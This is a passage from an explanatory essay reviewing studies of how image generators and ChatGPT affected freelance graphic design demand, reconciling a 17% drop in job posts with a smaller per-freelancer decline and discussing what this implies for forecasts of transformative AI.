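Demirci, Hannane and Zhu found a much larger effect in *Who Is AI Replacing?* (2025). After image generators appeared, job posts for image creation and graphic design fell by 17% relative to posts for jobs that depend on manual skills. In *Generative AI reduces demand for some freelance jobs*, The Decoder cautions that other causes may have contributed, such as the crisis in the games industry. Games companies buy a lot of art, so their troubles could reduce design posts without affecting the comparison group.

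A 17% fall and a 2% fall can both be right, because the first measures job posts by clients and the second measures jobs per freelancer. Suppose 100 designers share 100 jobs, then the number of jobs falls to 83 and 15 designers close their accounts. The remaining 85 have 0.98 jobs each, only about 2% fewer than before. Hui and colleagues could see only profiles still active in April 2023, so their figure would miss the people who had left. It is unknown whether this explains the gap, since the two studies also differ in their job categories and methods.

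*AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) mentions double-digit declines in graphic design and 3D modelling after the release of the image models. These are probably Demirci and colleagues' results, so they shouldn't count as a third study. By contrast, according to *AI-Driven Transformation of Digital Platform Work* (2026), Jing Liu and colleagues found in 2023 that ChatGPT reduced demand for some kinds of work on Upwork, but found no such effect for image-based work. They thought the image tools of the time were too narrow. None of these studies gives a separate figure for illustrators, whose losses may have been larger or smaller than those of logo designers.

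*Using the Tool That Replaces You* (2026) reports interviews with 30 freelancers in Bangladesh, including 11 in design and media. Ten of the 11 used AI tools, and seven said AI was replacing work. One said that a logo used to take three to five days and that AI could now make one in at most 15 minutes. If clients cared only about the finished file, a speedup that large would have destroyed most of the market. The much smaller declines on Upwork in 2022 and 2023 suggest that early image models couldn't yet do what clients wanted, or that many clients hadn't tried them.

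Some of the work has changed instead of disappearing. *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (2026) tracks Upwork posts that call for AI skills, AI tools or improvements to something an AI has made, and finds that this demand was shifting toward creative production at an early stage. A client might still pay an artist to correct the hands in a generated picture, for example, though probably less than for the whole picture.

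Some clients apparently changed what they bought within a year, which is evidence against the view that businesses would take decades to make any use of image models. But a loss of even 17% of posts in one category of freelance work is tiny compared with the industrial revolution, and *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) finds that studies have so far reported limited evidence of effects on the labour market as a whole. An early drop in orders for logos should hardly move a forecast of transformative AI, because it seems about as likely in a world where AI transforms the economy by 2040 as in one where it doesn't.
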